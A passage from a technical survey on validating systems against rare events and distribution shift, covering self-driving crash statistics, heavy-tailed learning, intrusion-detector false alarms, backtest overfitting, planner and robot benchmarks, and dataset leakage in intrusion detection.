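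A researcher writing in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a launch, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. Suppose the human death rate is 1 per 100 million miles, and a car has either a tenth of that rate or twice it. After 100 million miles without a death, someone who started 90% sure of the lower rate should be 98% sure, and someone who started 50% sure should be 87% sure. The researcher has also worked on versions of this reasoning that allow for changes to the car or its use, but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the result depends heavily on the starting confidence.

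### When fixing known failures hardly helps

Builders can also lower the failure rate by fixing each hazard that the fleet meets. How well this works depends on how many kinds of hazard share the risk. Imagine two places where a car meets some dangerous hazard once per million miles. In one of them there are 10 kinds of hazard, and each turns up once per 10 million miles. In the other there are 10,000 kinds, and each turns up once per 10 billion miles. A fleet drives 100 million miles in each place, and its engineers permanently fix every kind it meets. If kind $i$ turns up at rate $q_i$ per mile, the chance that the fleet hasn't met it after $N$ miles is $e^{-q_i N}$, so the remaining risk is

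$$\sum_i q_i\, e^{-q_i N}.$$

If there are 10 kinds of rare event, the risk falls by more than 99.99%. If there are 10,000, it falls by 1%, because the fleet has encountered only about 100 of them.

Both fleets record about 100 incidents, so telling which place a fleet is in depends on how often the same kinds of incident repeat. By a standard estimate from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is roughly the share of past incidents whose kind has appeared only once. That share is close to zero where there are 10 kinds and close to 100% where there are 10,000.

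In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, the engineer Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks real roads resemble the place with 10,000 kinds. He compares collecting driving data to studying a lottery by buying a million tickets. The chance that the sample includes a Powerball grand prize, the outcome that matters most, is about 0.3%. Koopman also doubts that retraining always removes a known failure, particularly in networks that learn the whole path from camera image to steering command. If he is right, the 1% in the example is too optimistic.

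### Why rare cases are hard to learn

Even a hazard that appears in the data may have little effect on training. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, trace this to the gradient, the set of small changes to a network's weights that would most improve its performance. Training programs estimate the gradient by averaging over a batch of examples. Suppose only dangerous events contribute to the true average, and they make up a fraction $10^{-r}$ of the data. Ordinary examples then cancel out on average but add noise to any one batch. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the estimate is at least $10^r$ times what it would be if the program set the contributions of ordinary examples to zero. For one-in-a-million events, a program that includes those contributions needs a batch at least a million times as large for the same precision.

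The proof assumes that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, and that a single example's gradient is typically as large for ordinary events as for dangerous ones. For a car learning to drive, the first assumption is most plausible late in training, when the network has mastered routine traffic. Liu and Feng defend the second mainly for the start of training, when the weights are still random. They say that neither assumption has to hold exactly, but the factor of $10^r$ is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

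Discarding ordinary data is therefore one remedy, if engineers can tell which events are dangerous. According to Liu and Feng, existing ways of rebalancing data can handle imbalances of up to about 1,000 to 1, but those in safety-critical perception often exceed a million to 1. The problem also gets worse as cars become safer, because they produce fewer failures to learn from. Liu and Feng consider the shape of the tail inessential. This seems to contradict Koopman, but they are asking how hard a rare event is to learn, while the shape matters for how much risk remains after engineers have fixed the events they know about.

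Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's opinion post *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (May 2026) focuses on the shape of the tail. In their model, 90% of training examples show one common situation with two equally good answers, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. Each example records only one answer, chosen by a coin flip. The other 10% are rare cases with one right answer each, and the frequency of the $i$-th most common case is proportional to $i^{-\beta}$, so a smaller $\beta$ means a heavier tail. A network with one hidden layer learns from the examples one at a time.

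Over $T$ examples, a rare case with probability $p$ appears about $pT$ times, and each appearance pushes the relevant weight the right way. The coin flips push it in random directions, which leaves a net error of about $\sqrt{T/d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. The network learns the case when the signal exceeds the noise:

$$pT \gtrsim \sqrt{T/d} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}.$$

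A case ten times as rare needs 100 times as much data. The amount of data $T$ needed to reduce the total probability of unlearned cases to $\epsilon$ grows as $\epsilon^{-2\beta/(\beta-1)}$. Halving $\epsilon$ takes 16 times as much data when $\beta = 2$ and 1,024 times as much when $\beta = 1.25$.

Rarity alone accounts for part of the extra data needed. If there were no coin flips and a single example were enough to learn a case, halving $\epsilon$ would still take 4 times the data with $\beta = 2$ and 32 times with $\beta = 1.25$. The rest comes from noise, and depends on the training method and on how ambiguous the common examples are. The derivation compares orders of magnitude for one simple network. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture, but don't prove, that deeper networks would do worse.

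They also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Both help to run Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, and they present the result as a warning against relying on ever more data. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), a companion post published the same day, they promote Meteor, Mobileye's in-house tool for the problem. Meteor produces a candidate description of a failure, such as "torso visible, no legs", and finds or generates variations of it. Variations that the driving network also fails on become training data. Their commercial interest doesn't affect whether the mathematics is correct, but it might have influenced their choice of assumptions.

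### What rare cases share

In the Mobileye model, the right answer to each rare case can be set at random, independently of all the others, so learning one case teaches the network nothing about the next. Real hazards are seldom so unrelated. A driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway can still avoid it, because it is a large object in the lane. Liu and Feng point out that people typically learn to drive in under 100 hours, and they list better generalisation and reasoning among their remedies. (Those people have also spent years learning how objects move.)

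Suppose a scene combines one of 50 objects, 20 road layouts, 10 kinds of weather and 10 kinds of lighting. There are 100,000 possible scenes but only 90 parts. If each part affects the right response independently, a system that has learned the 90 parts can handle every scene. If pairs of parts also interact, there are 2,500 pairs to learn, which is still far fewer than 100,000.

In the earlier example of 10,000 kinds of hazard, if each fix also removes 99 related kinds, the risk after 100 million miles falls by 63% instead of 1%.

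Koopman answers that familiar parts can change meaning in combination. A scene with a person, a pole and a stop sign may show someone resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, or a road worker holding up a stop sign on a pole. The car should stop at the ordinary sign and continue when the way is clear, but it has to wait for the worker to turn the other one. A system that learned the three parts separately would treat both scenes alike. The heavy-tail argument therefore applies fully only to hazards that share no useful structure with known ones, and experiments would have to determine how much of the remaining risk those hazards account for.

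### False alarms when attacks are rare

For an intrusion detector, rare attacks cause trouble even when it recognises almost all of them. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate is what limits such a detector. If a fraction $\pi$ of traffic is malicious, the detector catches a share $d$ of it, and its false-positive rate is $f$, then Bayes' theorem gives

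$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a network carries 10 million flows a day, of which 100 are malicious. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise 99 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms would be correct. Perfect detection would add only one true alarm and leave the precision at about 1%.

Now suppose the company adopts new software whose harmless traffic looks unusual, and this drift doubles the false-positive rate. The last column of the table assumes that analysts have time to check 500 alarms a day and can't tell in advance which are genuine.

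| | False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Attacks found per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drift | 0.1% | 99 | 10,000 | 0.98% | 4.9 |
| After drift | 0.2% | 99 | 20,000 | 0.49% | 2.5 |

The detector still flags 99% of attacks, and its overall accuracy falls only from 99.9% to 99.8%, yet the analysts find half as many attacks. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce the false alarms but cause the detector to miss more attacks.

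Axelsson's example had a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten records. According to Beznosov's lecture slides *Intrusion Detection* (2012), which reproduce the calculation, a perfect detection rate with one false positive per 100,000 records gives a precision of 66%. At one per 1,000, precision drops to about 2%. Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about alarms by that point, but only field records can show whether they do.

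Reaching 50% precision in the 10-million-flow example would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000. Reaching 99%, the threshold that Microsoft states for automatic isolation, would require a rate of about 1 in 10 million. A second check that passes 99% of the genuine alarms and only 1% of the false ones would leave 98 true and 100 false alarms, raising precision to about 50%. This requires the two checks to make different mistakes, but unfamiliar new software may well trigger false alarms in both.

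### Few crises and many backtests

Fifty years of daily American share prices give a trading firm about 12,600 observations but perhaps only five severe crises, among them the crashes of 1987, 2008 and 2020. The hundreds of bad days in 2008 had largely the same causes, so they are closer to one example than to hundreds. If a trading rule survived all five crises, the 95% upper bound on its chance of failing in the next one is 45%. (This comes from the exact formula, because $3/N$ is too crude for so few trials.) The bound assumes that the next crisis resembles the earlier ones.

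Adding more shares doesn't help much, because they tend to fall together. When $m$ shares all have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, they give as much information about the average fall as

$$\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent shares. For 500 shares with a correlation of 0.5, that is about two.

Firms also weaken their evidence by trying many strategies on the same prices and keeping the best. Traders often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above a safe investment divided by the standard deviation of that return. Over a backtest of $Y$ years, a worthless strategy has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of zero, but luck moves the measured value by about $1/\sqrt{Y}$ in either direction, which is 0.45 for five years of data. With that much data, the best of 100 independent worthless strategies will on average have a measured Sharpe ratio of about 1.1,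 or 2.5 times 0.45, and the best of 1,000 will have one of about 1.45.

The minimum backtest length is the number of years of data at which the best of a given number of worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio no higher than some target. For a target of 1, a firm that tries 45 strategies needs five years of data, and one that tries 1,000 needs between ten and eleven.

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct a single result for the number of attempts and for returns that don't follow a bell curve:

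$$\text{DSR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1 - \gamma_3\,SR + \tfrac{\gamma_4-1}{4}\,SR^2}}\right).$$

Here $SR$ is the measured Sharpe ratio per period, $SR_0$ is the value that the best of the worthless strategies would reach by luck, and $T$ is the number of periods. $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. The skewness $\gamma_3$ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis $\gamma_4$ is above 3 when extreme returns are more common than a normal curve predicts.

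Suppose a firm tries 100 strategies on 60 months of prices and the best has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, or 0.433 a month. If the firm had tried only that strategy, $SR_0$ would be zero and the formula would give 99.9%. With 100 attempts, $SR_0$ is 0.327 a month and the deflated figure is 78%, well short of the usual 95%. If the returns also have a skewness of −2 and a kurtosis of 10, the deflated figure falls to 71%. Harvey (2013) proposes a similar "haircut" for reported Sharpe ratios.

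Both corrections need a full count of the attempts, including abandoned drafts and automatically tested variants. They can't correct for a crisis that is missing from the data. For example, a strategy might gain 0.5% in a normal month and lose 70% in a crash month, which comes once in ten years on average. It loses money in the long run, but a five-year backtest has about a 60% chance of containing no crash. The backtest would then show 60 monthly gains in a row. The deflated Sharpe ratio would show no sign of the crash either, because its skewness estimate comes from the same 60 months.

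## Experiments on driving and robot controllers

In an experiment, researchers can change one condition, keep the controller fixed and attribute any drop in performance to the change. This is rarely possible with road records, because weather, traffic and software all vary together. However, experiments cover only the changes researchers think to test, and most are run in simulation.

### Scoring a path and driving it

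In an open-loop test, a planner (the part of a driving system that chooses the car's path) receives a moment from a recorded drive and proposes a path for the next few seconds. A program measures how far this path is from the one the human driver took. The planner then receives the next recorded moment, regardless of the path it proposed. In a closed-loop test, a simulator moves the car along the proposed path, and the planner must continue from there.

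Suppose a planner drifts 10 cm to the left every second and never corrects it. Its error stays small in an open-loop test, because the test puts it back on the human driver's path at each step. In a closed-loop test, it is 1.5 metres off course after 15 seconds and probably in another lane. Only the closed-loop test shows policy-induced shift and the compounding errors that come with it.

Open-loop tests can also give good scores to planners that ignore the road. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which programs scored well on nuScenes, a widely used driving dataset, by extending the car's recent motion without using the camera images. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan simulator and dataset, found that learned planners did very well in open-loop tests but struggled in closed-loop ones. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula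 that adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead, got the best closed-loop scores. It may have had an unfair advantage, since a similar formula controlled the other simulated cars.

Closed-loop results depend on how the simulated traffic behaves. If other road users replay their recorded movements, they may drive into the tested car when it isn't where the human driver was. If the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) controls them, they react only to the vehicle ahead in their own lane. *When Planners Meet Reality* (2025) replaced IDM with a learned model of traffic, tested 14 planners and concluded that IDM traffic makes planners look better than they are.

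### New streets and disturbed steering

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran closed-loop tests of five planners from the nuPlan benchmark, whose data come from North America and Singapore. PDM-Closed follows hand-written rules. PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner imitate human drivers, and PLUTO adds a layer of rules. CaRL was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for progress, safety and comfort.

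To test the planner on different streets, the researchers converted drone recordings into 1,182 simulated scenes from four German cities and San Francisco, with far more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's usual scenes. A drone records people whom a car's sensors would miss, such as those behind a parked van. In scenes recorded from a car, a planner that leaves the human driver's path can enter a space that is empty in the simulation only because the car's sensors couldn't see into it. For each drone scene, a program picked one of the recorded cars, and the planner drove it for 15 seconds.

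To disturb execution, they added random errors to the planner's acceleration and steering commands. One kind of error, jitter, is drawn afresh at every step. The other, drift, carries over from one step to the next, as the push of a crosswind does:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \theta x_k\,\Delta t + \sigma\sqrt{\Delta t}\,\varepsilon_k.$$

Here $x_k$ is the error added to the command at step $k$, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step, $\varepsilon_k$ is a new random number and $\sigma$ sets the size of the disturbance. The term with $\theta$ pulls the error back towards zero. Since $\theta$ is 2 per second, a disturbance lasts about half a second.

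The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, obedience to traffic rules, progress and comfort. A serious safety violation gives zero for the scene. These are the results with replayed traffic and, where there is drift, the strongest of three levels:

| Planner | Familiar cities | Familiar cities, drift | New streets | New streets, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 93 | 70 | 48 | 41 |
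| PlanTF (imitation) | 84 | 43 | 34 | 23 |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 93 | 63 | 37 | 30 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 90 | 53 | 37 | 30 |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 94 | 87 | 73 | 69 |

CaRL beat PDM-Closed by 1 point in familiar cities and by 24.5 points on new streets, so testing only in familiar cities would have revealed almost none of the difference. PLUTO had the largest drop in any one city, scoring 12 in Sindelfingen, 87% below its score in familiar cities.

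The scores on new streets would probably have been even lower under nuPlan's standard limits. Canevaro and colleagues let cars stray up to 3 metres outside the drivable area instead of 0.3, and halved the minimum time to collision to 0.5 seconds. They loosened the limits because the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the standard ones, compared with about 91 under the looser ones.

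CaRL led mostly because it kept moving. It covered 83% of the distance that human drivers did, while the other planners covered between 36% and 50%. But it also caused a collision in about 11% of the scenes, the same share as PDM-Closed. When the other cars reacted to the planner, CaRL caused collisions in about 16% of scenes and PDM-Closed in 10%, so CaRL had the best overall score but wasn't the safest planner. Switching to this reactive IDM traffic also raised PLUTO's score from 37 to 63, perhaps because IDM cars leave more room than human drivers do.

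Canevaro and colleagues suggest that CaRL copes better because reinforcement learning makes it explore. During training, its random actions take it off course and it has to find its way back. Its reward also resembles the benchmark's score, which could have helped. However, PDM-Closed has similar goals and still lost half its score, so the reward can't be the whole explanation. The test included only one reinforcement-learning planner, so the cause remains uncertain, and the researchers leave the question open.

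Drift harmed every planner more than jitter did, even though a drift error is typically about half as large at any moment (its standard deviation is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\theta}$, which is $\sigma/2$ here). Jitter errors partly cancel out, whereas drift pushes the same way for several steps. In one run, drift gradually carried Diffusion Planner out of its lane and into oncoming traffic. The imitation planners had been trained with artificially displaced positions, but that wasn't enough to prevent such failures.

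Combining new streets with drift gave the lowest scores. Drift cut PlanTF's score by 49% in familiar cities but only 32% on new streets, possibly because a car that has already nearly stopped can't drift far.

### Rare situations from real drives

Most of the *Shift & Drift* scenes show everyday traffic in unfamiliar places. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* introduced an earlier set of novel driving scenes, CARNOVEL, in 2020, when no benchmark tested how well a car's controls coped with such scenes. The paper also proposed a planner that accounts for its own uncertainty and can ask an expert driver for help if no action looks safe enough. The planner recovered from some of the shifts but not all.

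Waymo's WOD-E2E contains 4,021 segments of rare situations on real roads, each 20 seconds long with views from eight cameras. The situations include a flock of birds, a falling scooter, cyclists losing control, and construction zones, where real driverless cars have also failed.

To find out how rare such situations are, Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Automatic filters kept 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total, or about one mile in 3,100. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles. This figure combines all the hazards in the collection, so each particular hazard is rarer. Together, they are still far more common than extreme events such as fatal crashes, which occur about once in 90 million miles in the US. The filters rely mainly on labels from Waymo's software, so they could miss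 a hazard that the software failed to recognise.

In an emergency there may be several good responses, and the recorded driver chose only one of them. WOD-E2E therefore scores planners against human ratings. For the critical moment in each segment, trained raters choose three possible paths and give each up to 10 points. They deduct 2 points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one path must be good enough to score 6. A program then compares the planner's path with each rated path, 3 and 5 seconds ahead, and awards

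$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)},$$

where $s$ is the raters' score and $d$ is the distance between the two paths divided by the permitted distance. At 25 mph or more, the permitted distance 3 seconds ahead is 1 metre sideways and 4 metres along the road, and $d$ uses whichever direction gives the larger ratio. A planner within these limits gets the full score $s$, and one at twice the limit gets a tenth of it. The program takes the best match among the three paths, averages over the two times and raises any result below 4 to 4.

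The ranking depends on the measure. One planner, WayNet, came closer to the recorded driver's path than almost all the others but scored well below most of them on the raters' measure.

Poutine was the best planner in the results Xu and colleagues list from Waymo's 2025 challenge, scoring 7.99. Swin-Trajectory, a much simpler network, scored 7.54. Poutine uses a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a path, and its builders trained it with the benchmark's score as the reward. Training Waymo's baseline on WOD-E2E's rare examples raised its score on an internal test only slightly, from 7.14 to 7.22.

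Because the minimum score is 4, a planner can make some very bad choices and still have a high average. A planner that turns right when every rated path turns left still receives 4 points. If it scored 8.5 in nine segments out of ten and 4 for a disastrous choice in the tenth, its average would be 8.05, slightly above the 2025 leader's.

WOD-E2E is also an open-loop test, so a planner's choices don't affect the situations it faces next. Xu and colleagues attribute this design to the cost of simulating realistic camera images. In *Shift & Drift*, the planner's choices do affect what happens next, but the simulator provides the exact position of every road user, so the test leaves out perception errors. Neither benchmark tests a whole system, from camera to steering, on rare events while its mistakes accumulate.

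### Whether robustness carries over

In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined whether controllers that withstand one kind of shift also withstand others. They compared 14 reinforcement-learning methods designed for robustness with six standard ones on simulated walking robots, robot arms, mazes and vehicles. They trained each controller, froze it and then changed the conditions. For the walking robots, they changed gravity, body size or motor strength by 10% at the mildest level and 40% at the strongest.

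The robust methods led by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest level of change and 5.1 at the strongest, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. Both groups got worse as the changes grew, and robust training helped least at the strongest level.

The shift that a method was designed for didn't reliably predict where it would do best. ATLA-SA, which trains against an opponent that falsifies what the controller observes, came first among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, both when observations were disturbed and when actions were. Some of this success could come from longer training, since ATLA-SA had about 5 million training steps and the standard method it builds on had 2 million. Domain randomisation, designed for changes in physics, led under those changes and also under delays.

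Chen and colleagues then applied several kinds of shift at once to ATLA-SA and to RORL, the strongest method that learns from fixed data. Both fell below half their normal scores, and the combined shifts lowered their scores more than any single shift did. But some of the ranges were extreme; for example, the parts of one robot arm could weigh anywhere from 3% to 32 times their normal weight.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) ran similar tests on 17 robot controllers. The controllers move a simulated arm based on camera images and a written instruction, such as to put a can of soup in a basket. Under normal conditions, they succeeded in 64% to 98% of attempts. When something changed partway through the task, such as the position of an object, the average success rate fell by 26.5 percentage points. Some controllers still made the grasping motion after the researchers had removed the object, or made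 nearly the same movements when the instruction was meaningless.

Combined changes caused many more failures. The controller $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 70% of attempts under one change and 92.5% under another. When both changes occurred together, it succeeded in 12.5% of attempts, compared with the roughly 65% expected if they caused failures independently. Four other controllers also succeeded in between 9% and 13% of attempts under this pair.

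That result calls for caution because the five controllers could all have scored 12.5% because the combination made most of the tasks impossible. The test has eight tasks, and a controller that always completed one and never the other seven would get that score. The human reviewers' six rounds of checks covered the single changes, so they don't rule this out. Other pairs of changes also reduced success, but with less uniform scores. For example, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in only 17.5% of attempts when it had to recover from a disturbance and also received a reworded instruction with the same meaning, though it coped well with each alone.

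*LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested whether a little extra training would help. The researchers gave $\pi_{0.5}$ ten demonstrations on each of eight training tasks, covering five kinds of change, and then tested it on other tasks with the same kinds of change. Its average success rate rose from 48% to 70%. More than two-thirds of the gain came from tasks with obstacles in the arm's path, where success rose from 20% to 96%. With a shifted camera, success rose only from 8% to 21%. The training improved performance on new tasks, but the experiment didn't test new kinds of change.

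Making five controllers hold still after a disturbance raised success by 19 to 28 points for four of them and lowered it by 16 points for the fifth. Replaying a movement that had worked under normal conditions lowered average success for all five.

### What robustness costs in normal conditions

In the earlier example of the brisk and cautious cars, the cautious one was safer on ice but did worse on dry days. The experiments show no consistent trade-off of this kind. CaRL had the highest score both in familiar cities and under every shift. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* includes two versions of a controller called OpenVLA-OFT, one of which had extra training on an older set of altered tasks. The extra training barely lowered success in normal attempts (92.1%, against 92.5% without it), but it also didn't help with the new mid-task changes (63.8%, against 64.3%).

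Controllers can fail in ways the main score doesn't measure. In one *RobustRLlib* test, a robot arm had to open a drawer under altered conditions. A controller trained with domain randomisation and one trained with an added safety penalty both succeeded in 99.6% of attempts, but the first exceeded its limit on joint strain in every attempt and the second in only 16%.

Training on varied road surfaces has given encouraging results for steering on ice. In *Dynamics Distillation for Efficient and Transferable Control Learning*, Gu, Chitta and colleagues (2026) recorded eight hours of human driving in a detailed but slow vehicle simulator, half on dry asphalt and half on a mixture of asphalt and ice. They trained a network on these recordings to predict how the car moves, then put the network inside a much faster simulator. They used the faster simulator to train a steering and braking controller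 on recorded Waymo routes, switching the surface at random. They then tested the controller in the detailed simulator on a race track with ice patches.

Gu and colleagues report that controllers trained this way handled sudden changes of grip reliably without further training. The standard version does not estimate grip separately, and the surface type is not one of its inputs. It does measure the car's sideways speed and rate of turn, which change when the car slides, so it can respond to ice without identifying it. However, the tests used a simulated car and the same two surfaces as in training. The result supports varied training for shifts that builders can foresee, but it doesn't show how the controllers would handle gravel or a flooded road.

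### Whether more data helps with rare cases

Waymo's *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) examined how much a planner gains from more data and computing power. Waymo trained networks of different sizes on 500,000 hours of driving to predict the movements of road users and plan the car's own path. The prediction error fell as a power law of computing power, so each doubling of computing power cut the error by about the same proportion. Closed-loop results also improved, which showed that larger networks drove better as well as matching recordings more closely.

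The power law describes average performance over the driving data, and rare cases hardly affect that average. Suppose situations like those in WOD-E2E make up 0.03% of the data and have ten times the usual error. They would contribute about 0.3% of the total error, so the average would fall by only that much even if the network learned to handle them perfectly. According to the heavy-tail argument, progress on these cases will be much slower than on common ones. Testing this would require separate curves for rare cases, ideally grouped by how often each kind appears in training.

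### Making dangerous encounters more frequent

Even a good closed-loop simulator takes a long time to estimate a crash rate if it reproduces ordinary traffic, because nearly all the simulated miles are uneventful. Accelerated testing makes dangerous encounters more common and then corrects the result, a statistical technique called importance sampling. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, a paper in *Nature*, applied it in these steps:

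1. They built a model of ordinary traffic from recorded driving, which gives the probability of each manoeuvre by the surrounding vehicles.
2. They trained simulated drivers to choose dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. To make this training practical, they cut the uneventful stretches out of the data and joined the critical moments together.
3. They let the car under test drive among these drivers and recorded each crash.
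4. They weighted each crash by how likely the surrounding manoeuvres would have been in ordinary traffic, compared with the test.

Over $n$ test encounters, the estimated crash rate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\,\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}.$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if encounter $i$ ended in a crash and 0 otherwise, and $z_i$ is the manoeuvres of the other vehicles. These manoeuvres have probability $p$ in ordinary traffic and $q$ in the test.

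Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one encounter out of 10,000, and the car crashes in 1% of those cases and in no others. Its crash rate is one per million encounters. If the simulated drivers cut in half the time, the car crashes once in 200 encounters. Each crash is then weighted by the real probability of a cut-in divided by the simulated one, which is 1/10,000 divided by 1/2, or 1/5,000. Multiplying 1/200 by 1/5,000 gives the correct rate of one per million. An estimate accurate to about 10% needs roughly 100 crashes, which takes 100 million ordinary encounters but only 20,000 accelerated ones.

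Feng and colleagues tested the method with a real car on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic. They found that it sped up testing by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. A speedup of that size would reduce the 272 million miles needed to match the human death rate to between 2,720 and 272,000 miles. But the simulator would also have to predict which crashes are fatal, which is harder than predicting that a crash occurs.

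The corrected estimate is only as accurate as the traffic model. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate. The simulated drivers also have to at least occasionally try every manoeuvre that could cause a crash, because the weights can't correct for a manoeuvre that never occurred in the test.

The method also cannot find hazards that are absent from the simulator. If the simulator has no flooded roads, their probability is zero in both the model of ordinary traffic and the test, and reweighting cannot change that. The test could then give a very low crash rate, with a narrow margin of error, for a car that would drive into deep water.

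## Experiments on intrusion detectors

Researchers usually test intrusion detectors on recorded traffic in which every flow has a label. Any number of detectors can process the same recording, and researchers need no simulator to test those that only raise alarms. However, many recordings come from laboratory networks with staged attacks, and the results depend heavily on how researchers divide a recording into training and test data.

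### Near-copies of the same attack

Researchers often divide the flows at random, for example 60% for training and 40% for testing. If an attack tool sends 10,000 nearly identical flows in an hour, about 6,000 of them end up in the training set and 4,000 in the test set, so a detector that has only memorised this tool's traffic will score well. That score is poor evidence of how the detector would handle a different tool.

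*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026), a June preprint that has not had peer review, measured how much the split matters. Its author used CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a widely used dataset from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity that covers ten days of staged attacks. After cleaning, it had about 876,000 flows in 15 classes: harmless traffic and 14 kinds of attack. For each class, the F1 score combines precision $P$ with recall $R$, the share of that class's flows that the model recognises:

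$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average over all classes, so a rare attack counts as much as a common one. The author trained three kinds of model on 60% of the flows, chosen in three ways:

| Model | Random 60% | Earliest 60% of each class | Earliest 60% of the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.807 | 0.787 | 0.021 |
| LightGBM (boosted decision trees) | 0.824 | 0.811 | 0.025 |
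| Neural network | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.021 |

Different attacks ran on different days, so splitting the data at a single point in time left seven kinds of attack out of the training data. The random forest recognised none of them. It wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless flows, so an operator who judged it by its false alarms would not have noticed the problem.

The fall to 0.02 partly overstates the problem. A model can't predict a class that was missing from its training data, so it had to score zero on those seven attacks even if it flagged them as some other attack. The author calls this split a deliberate worst case. The author also concluded that gradual drift was mild because the other two columns agreed closely. But splitting within each class doesn't remove the near-copies, since the last 40% of a staged attack may follow the first 60% by minutes and use the same tool and machines.

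Tests in which detectors only classify flows as hostile or harmless avoid the naming problem, but they also show large drops. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* replayed the older CICIDS2017 dataset in time order and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless flows let through. A detector trained on Wednesday's traffic scored 51.8% on Friday's, and one trained on Thursday's scored 49.0%, where guessing would score 50%.

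A detector that learns only from harmless traffic can't benefit from near-copies of attacks. After one day of such training on CICIDS2017, *IDSForge* had an F1 score of 97.55% on a week of attacks, while the two best detectors trained on labelled attacks reached 78.57% and 63.29% after two days of training. These results come from IDSForge's own developers. Harmless traffic also has little time to change during a week on a laboratory network, and such changes should hurt this kind of detector most.

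Researchers have long criticised random splits. Sommer and Paxson pointed out in 2010 that few organisations used learned anomaly detectors despite extensive research on them, and named the difficulty of sound evaluation as one cause. TESSERACT (2019), by Pendlebury and colleagues, documented how ignoring time inflates the reported results of malware classifiers. Arp and colleagues catalogued a wider range of pitfalls in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022).

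### Duplicates and wrong labels

*Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* used parts of three public datasets (CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT) and found that between 11% and 36% of the rows in those parts repeated another row in every feature. In UNSW-NB15, 403 groups of identical rows had contradictory labels, so a detector that relies only on those features cannot classify every row correctly.

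Liu, Engelen and colleagues examined CIC-IDS2017 and CSE-CIC-IDS2018 in 2022. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* cites their work as evidence of errors in the labels and in how the datasets' creators staged the attacks. Careless preparation can add more errors. For example, the 2018 files give the day before the month, and software that expects the month first puts ten days of traffic into two, which ruins any split by time.

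These faults cast doubt on the near-perfect scores that many papers report from random splits of the two CIC datasets. If 2% of the labels are wrong, a detector that classifies every flow correctly will have a measured accuracy of 98%, so one that scores 99% must have reproduced some of the errors. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point between methods therefore mean very little. *IDSForge*'s F1 scores of at least 98.79% on six public datasets are less vulnerable to these faults because the detector had no attacks to memorise, but wrong labels in the test data can still distort them.

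### Moving to another network

Several studies, including Cantone, Marrocco and Bria (2024), found that detectors trained on one dataset do not generalize to another. *The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* includes a similar test. It trains a random forest to separate harmless flows from denial-of-service floods in the 2018 dataset, then applies it to two days of CIC-DDoS2019, a collection of such floods. Matching the columns took work because only 24 features had the same name in both datasets, although 45 had the same meaning.

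The model classified almost all flows as harmless, although about 97% of them were attacks. Its Matthews correlation coefficient was −0.04 on one day and −0.08 on the other, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Of the 45 features, 36 had shifted past a conventional threshold for severe drift.

The author then used labels for the earliest flows of each day to adjust the model's output scores without retraining it. On the second day, labels for 1% of the flows, or about 12,000, raised the coefficient to 0.71. On the first day it never exceeded 0.26, even with about 210,000 labels. The model had ranked hostile flows above harmless ones fairly well on the second day but had used the wrong threshold. Changing the threshold could not fix the first day's results because the ranking was barely better than chance.

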